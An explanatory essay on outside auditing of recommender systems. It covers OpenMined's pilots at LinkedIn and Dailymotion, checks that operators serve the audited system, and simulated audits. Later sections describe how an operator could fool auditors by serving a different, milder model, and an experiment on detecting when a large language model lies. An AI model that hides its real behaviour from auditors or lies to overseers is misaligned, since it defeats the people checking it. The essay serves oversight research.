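Its first partner was Twitter. OpenMined's *Announcing our partnership with Twitter to advance algorithmic transparency* cites Twitter's study of political amplification as an example of research that outsiders might do this way. In September 2022 the project became part of the Christchurch Call, an alliance of governments and technology companies formed after the 2019 terrorist attack on two mosques in New Zealand. Microsoft pledged $500,000, according to OpenMined. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and OpenMined does not appear to have published any findings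 about the platform. *OpenMined*, a case study on the British government's website, reports that four outside researchers had used the software at LinkedIn and at Dailymotion, a French video platform, by the end of the first phase in November 2023.

Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe the procedure at Dailymotion. The company loaded its data onto a secure server and gave the researchers mock data to develop their code on. The researchers proposed to test whether the recommender favoured sexually suggestive or violent videos, and submitted their code with an explanation of what it would do. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal, let the code run and released the result. Because the researchers never saw the real data, the two sides could skip most of the usual legal review.

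The table combines details from OpenDP, which supplied the software for adding noise, and from *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025), a paper written mostly by OpenMined staff.

| | LinkedIn | Dailymotion |
|---|---|---|
| Data | About 70 million records, each for the top-ranked post in one session | 10 million video recommendations, with the company's "suggestiveness score" for each video |
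| Protection | Noise, with a privacy budget set by LinkedIn | Staff approved each query by hand |
| Share of recommendations that went to the top 10% of items | 25% with the AI ranker, 23% with the traditional one | 75% with the main algorithm, 48% with another |

The researchers had to rely on Dailymotion's own score to decide which videos counted as suggestive. They concluded that its algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive ones. The main algorithm, which handled 77% of traffic, recommended videos across the whole range of scores, while two others recommended only videos that scored below 0.5. Wagh and colleagues suspect that Dailymotion limited these two on purpose, to protect advertisers' brands or to comply with the law. An engineer could have quickly confirmed this, but the researchers had only the records.

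On LinkedIn, posts from technology, finance and law were two to three times as common as those industries' share of US employment would suggest. Wagh and colleagues present this as evidence that the method can uncover "subtle algorithmic biases", but the evidence is weak because office workers use LinkedIn more than cleaners or farm workers do, and their posts would be overrepresented without any ranking. To measure the ranking's effect, the researchers would also have needed the lower-ranked posts, but the data contained only the top post of each session. This also makes it risky to conclude, as OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* does, that LinkedIn distributes content more evenly than Dailymotion, since the two companies supplied different kinds of records.

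The researchers also had trouble because they could not see the real data. LinkedIn's mock data followed a bell curve with few outliers, but the real data had long tails and many outliers, so code that worked on the mock data ran into problems on the real data. The researchers had to send repeated requests to learn what the data looked like. An auditor with a fixed privacy budget could use up much of it this way before reaching the actual question. Companies could avoid some of this by publishing a few noisy statistics about each column at the start.

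Accounts of the privacy protection differ. The British case study says differential privacy was applied automatically to queries to both platforms, while Wagh and colleagues report that Dailymotion chose manual approval instead. A careful employee may spot a query that singles someone out, but manual approval provides no mathematical guarantee of privacy.

The case study concludes that privacy, security and intellectual property are "no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight. This is too strong, at least for intellectual property. Differential privacy hides information about individuals but not facts about the company. The noise it adds would barely change the finding that two of Dailymotion's algorithms avoid suggestive videos, which a competitor might find useful. A company therefore still has a reason to review results or have the auditor sign a non-disclosure agreement.

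The companies could also refuse any question, so Beers and Toner want a law that makes companies answer important ones. This matters because the published studies from the pilots did not examine whether recommenders lead people to terrorist content, the problem that had brought the alliance together.

### Is it the system that users get?

An operator could run the auditor's code correctly and still mislead the auditor by using altered logs or a different model. Imana and colleagues assume that the platform uses its live algorithm and reports the scores truthfully. They think the penalties for cheating would deter most companies and cite Volkswagen, which paid heavily for breaking emissions rules. But Volkswagen had programmed its cars to recognise the official test and pollute less during it, and this went undetected for years until independent researchers measured emissions on the road.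 The case supports outside checks at least as much as reliance on penalties.

Honest mistakes are probably more common than fraud. Facebook accidentally gave faulty data to academics in the Social Science One project, which undermined the research based on it. An auditor working on a copy of a model also risks studying an outdated version, because the live one keeps changing.

The cheapest check is to compare the operator's records with what people saw. The auditor first obtains the operator's logs for a month, then collects screen recordings or browser logs for the same month from volunteers whom the operator can't identify in advance. Every recommendation the volunteers were shown should also be in the operator's logs. If the operator had altered 1% of the records at random, 299 comparisons would give the auditor a 95% chance of finding at least one altered record, since 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05.

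This check requires a few hundred recordings and some time. It confirms what reached the screen, but not the scores or the items the system rejected. To test the model as well, the auditor could feed it the inputs logged for a volunteer's visit and see whether it puts the posts in the order the volunteer saw. A few mismatches could have innocent causes, such as a midday update or deliberate randomness. Frequent mismatches would mean the auditor has the wrong model or is missing part of the system.

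Dated snapshots make later changes detectable. Each day, the operator saves its code, trained models and settings, and calculates a cryptographic hash, a short string derived from the files. Changing a single character in the files produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make different files with the same hash. The operator sends the hash to a regulator or publishes it, which reveals nothing about the contents. If an auditor asks a year later for the system of 3 March, anyone can check that the files match the hash from that day.

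Hashing costs almost nothing, and storage is affordable. Assuming that one snapshot takes up a terabyte and storage costs $20 per terabyte a month, a year of daily snapshots would cost about $7,300 a month to keep:

365 × $20 = $7,300

Also saving everyone's viewing history each day would cost far more and could conflict with users' right to have their data deleted. A snapshot also doesn't prove that the saved system was the one in use. An operator could commit to a compliant model each day but serve users a different one.

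A zero-knowledge proof can narrow this gap. It lets the operator prove that the committed model produced a particular output from a particular input, without revealing the model. For example, a volunteer could record a feed, and the auditor could then demand proof that the model the operator committed to that morning had ranked those posts in that order. The operator wouldn't know beforehand which feeds the auditor would choose. An operator that had used another model could not produce a valid proof unless both models happened to give the same order.

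The main cost is computing power, because proving a calculation takes far more work than doing it, often thousands of times more. Suppose that ranking one feed takes a tenth of a second on one machine and that proving it takes 1,000 times as long. A proof for each of a billion feeds a day would then need more than a million machines:

1,000,000,000 × 100 seconds / 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.16 million

But proofs for 1,000 randomly chosen feeds would take one machine about 28 hours, so spot checks look realistic even if the overhead is ten times higher. The engineering would be harder, because a feed like X's depends on dozens of services and the proof would have to cover each of them. The proof also doesn't check the inputs. If the operator had secretly marked some users as less interested in politics, the feed could be biased even though the calculation was correct.

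Secure enclaves are a faster alternative. An enclave is a sealed-off part of a processor that the computer's owner cannot read or tamper with, and it issues a certificate showing which code it ran. Beers and Toner describe a trial in which OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used an enclave to test a language model on biology questions without letting the institute copy the model or Anthropic read the questions. The certificates proved that the enclave had run only the code both sides had approved. After setup, the test took less than two hours.

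The trial used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, so neither side had anything to keep secret. Larger models would need considerable engineering. Auditors also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and Wagh and colleagues warn of side-channel attacks, in which someone infers secrets from signs such as a chip's timing or power use. Most importantly for auditors, the certificate confirms the code but not the choice of model. In early 2025, OpenMined was still planning its protections against operators who swap models or delete logs.

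An enclave could also help with auditing recommenders by keeping the auditor's test cases secret, so that the operator can't adjust the system to pass them.

### Trading access for data and computing power

An auditor without full access may be able to compensate with more data or computing power. Simulated audits by Goyal and colleagues give an idea of how far this works. The auditors were small neural networks, and a larger network represented more computing power. At the lowest level of access, they received only the audited model's answer. At higher levels they received the raw score behind it, and then the model's hidden layers, the intermediate calculations that lead to the answer.

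The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Among the larger auditing networks, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Using a larger network cut it by 2 to 10 points, while seeing inside the model cut it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because the main difficulty in estimating a difference between averages is getting enough answers from the model. Platform-supported auditing fits this pattern well, since it requires more volunteers but keeps the model closed.

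The second task was to detect manipulated answers. When the auditor asked about one case, the developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a similar case with the opposite result. Goyal's team scored the auditing networks on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect detection gets 1. Networks that saw only the answers stayed at about 0.5 however much data and computing power they had, because a false answer looks like an honest one. On average, seeing the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05. More queries improved detection up to about 100 per model.

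Those gains bring the average to only about 0.69, so even an auditor who saw everything missed many false answers or raised many false alarms. The experiment tested only one type of auditing network, so other methods may do better.

In the third task, the auditor had to tell whether a large language model was lying. With 3,000 transcripts but no view inside the model, the score was 0.90. With access to one hidden layer and only 100 transcripts, it was slightly higher, at 0.92. With both the larger set of transcripts and inside access, it reached 0.98. But the networks had learned to recognise one kind of lie, and on other kinds, even those with the most data and full access averaged only 0.67. For some kinds, more access made the results worse. Auditors should therefore not assume that a tool calibrated on one type of problem will catch another.

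Nobody has run this experiment on a recommender. The first two tasks used small classifiers with five inputs each, and the third used four language models, so the numbers won't apply to one. The result for fairness gaps probably holds approximately for recommenders too, because the reasoning behind it applies to any average.

The result for manipulated answers is harder to apply to platforms. In the experiment, the developer returned an honest model's answer to the wrong question, which left traces in the hidden layers. A platform that wanted to deceive an auditor could instead present a second model with a milder ranking and run every query through it. That model's layers would be consistent with its answers, so inspecting them would not reveal the deception. The auditor would have to compare the model's rankings with what real users saw.
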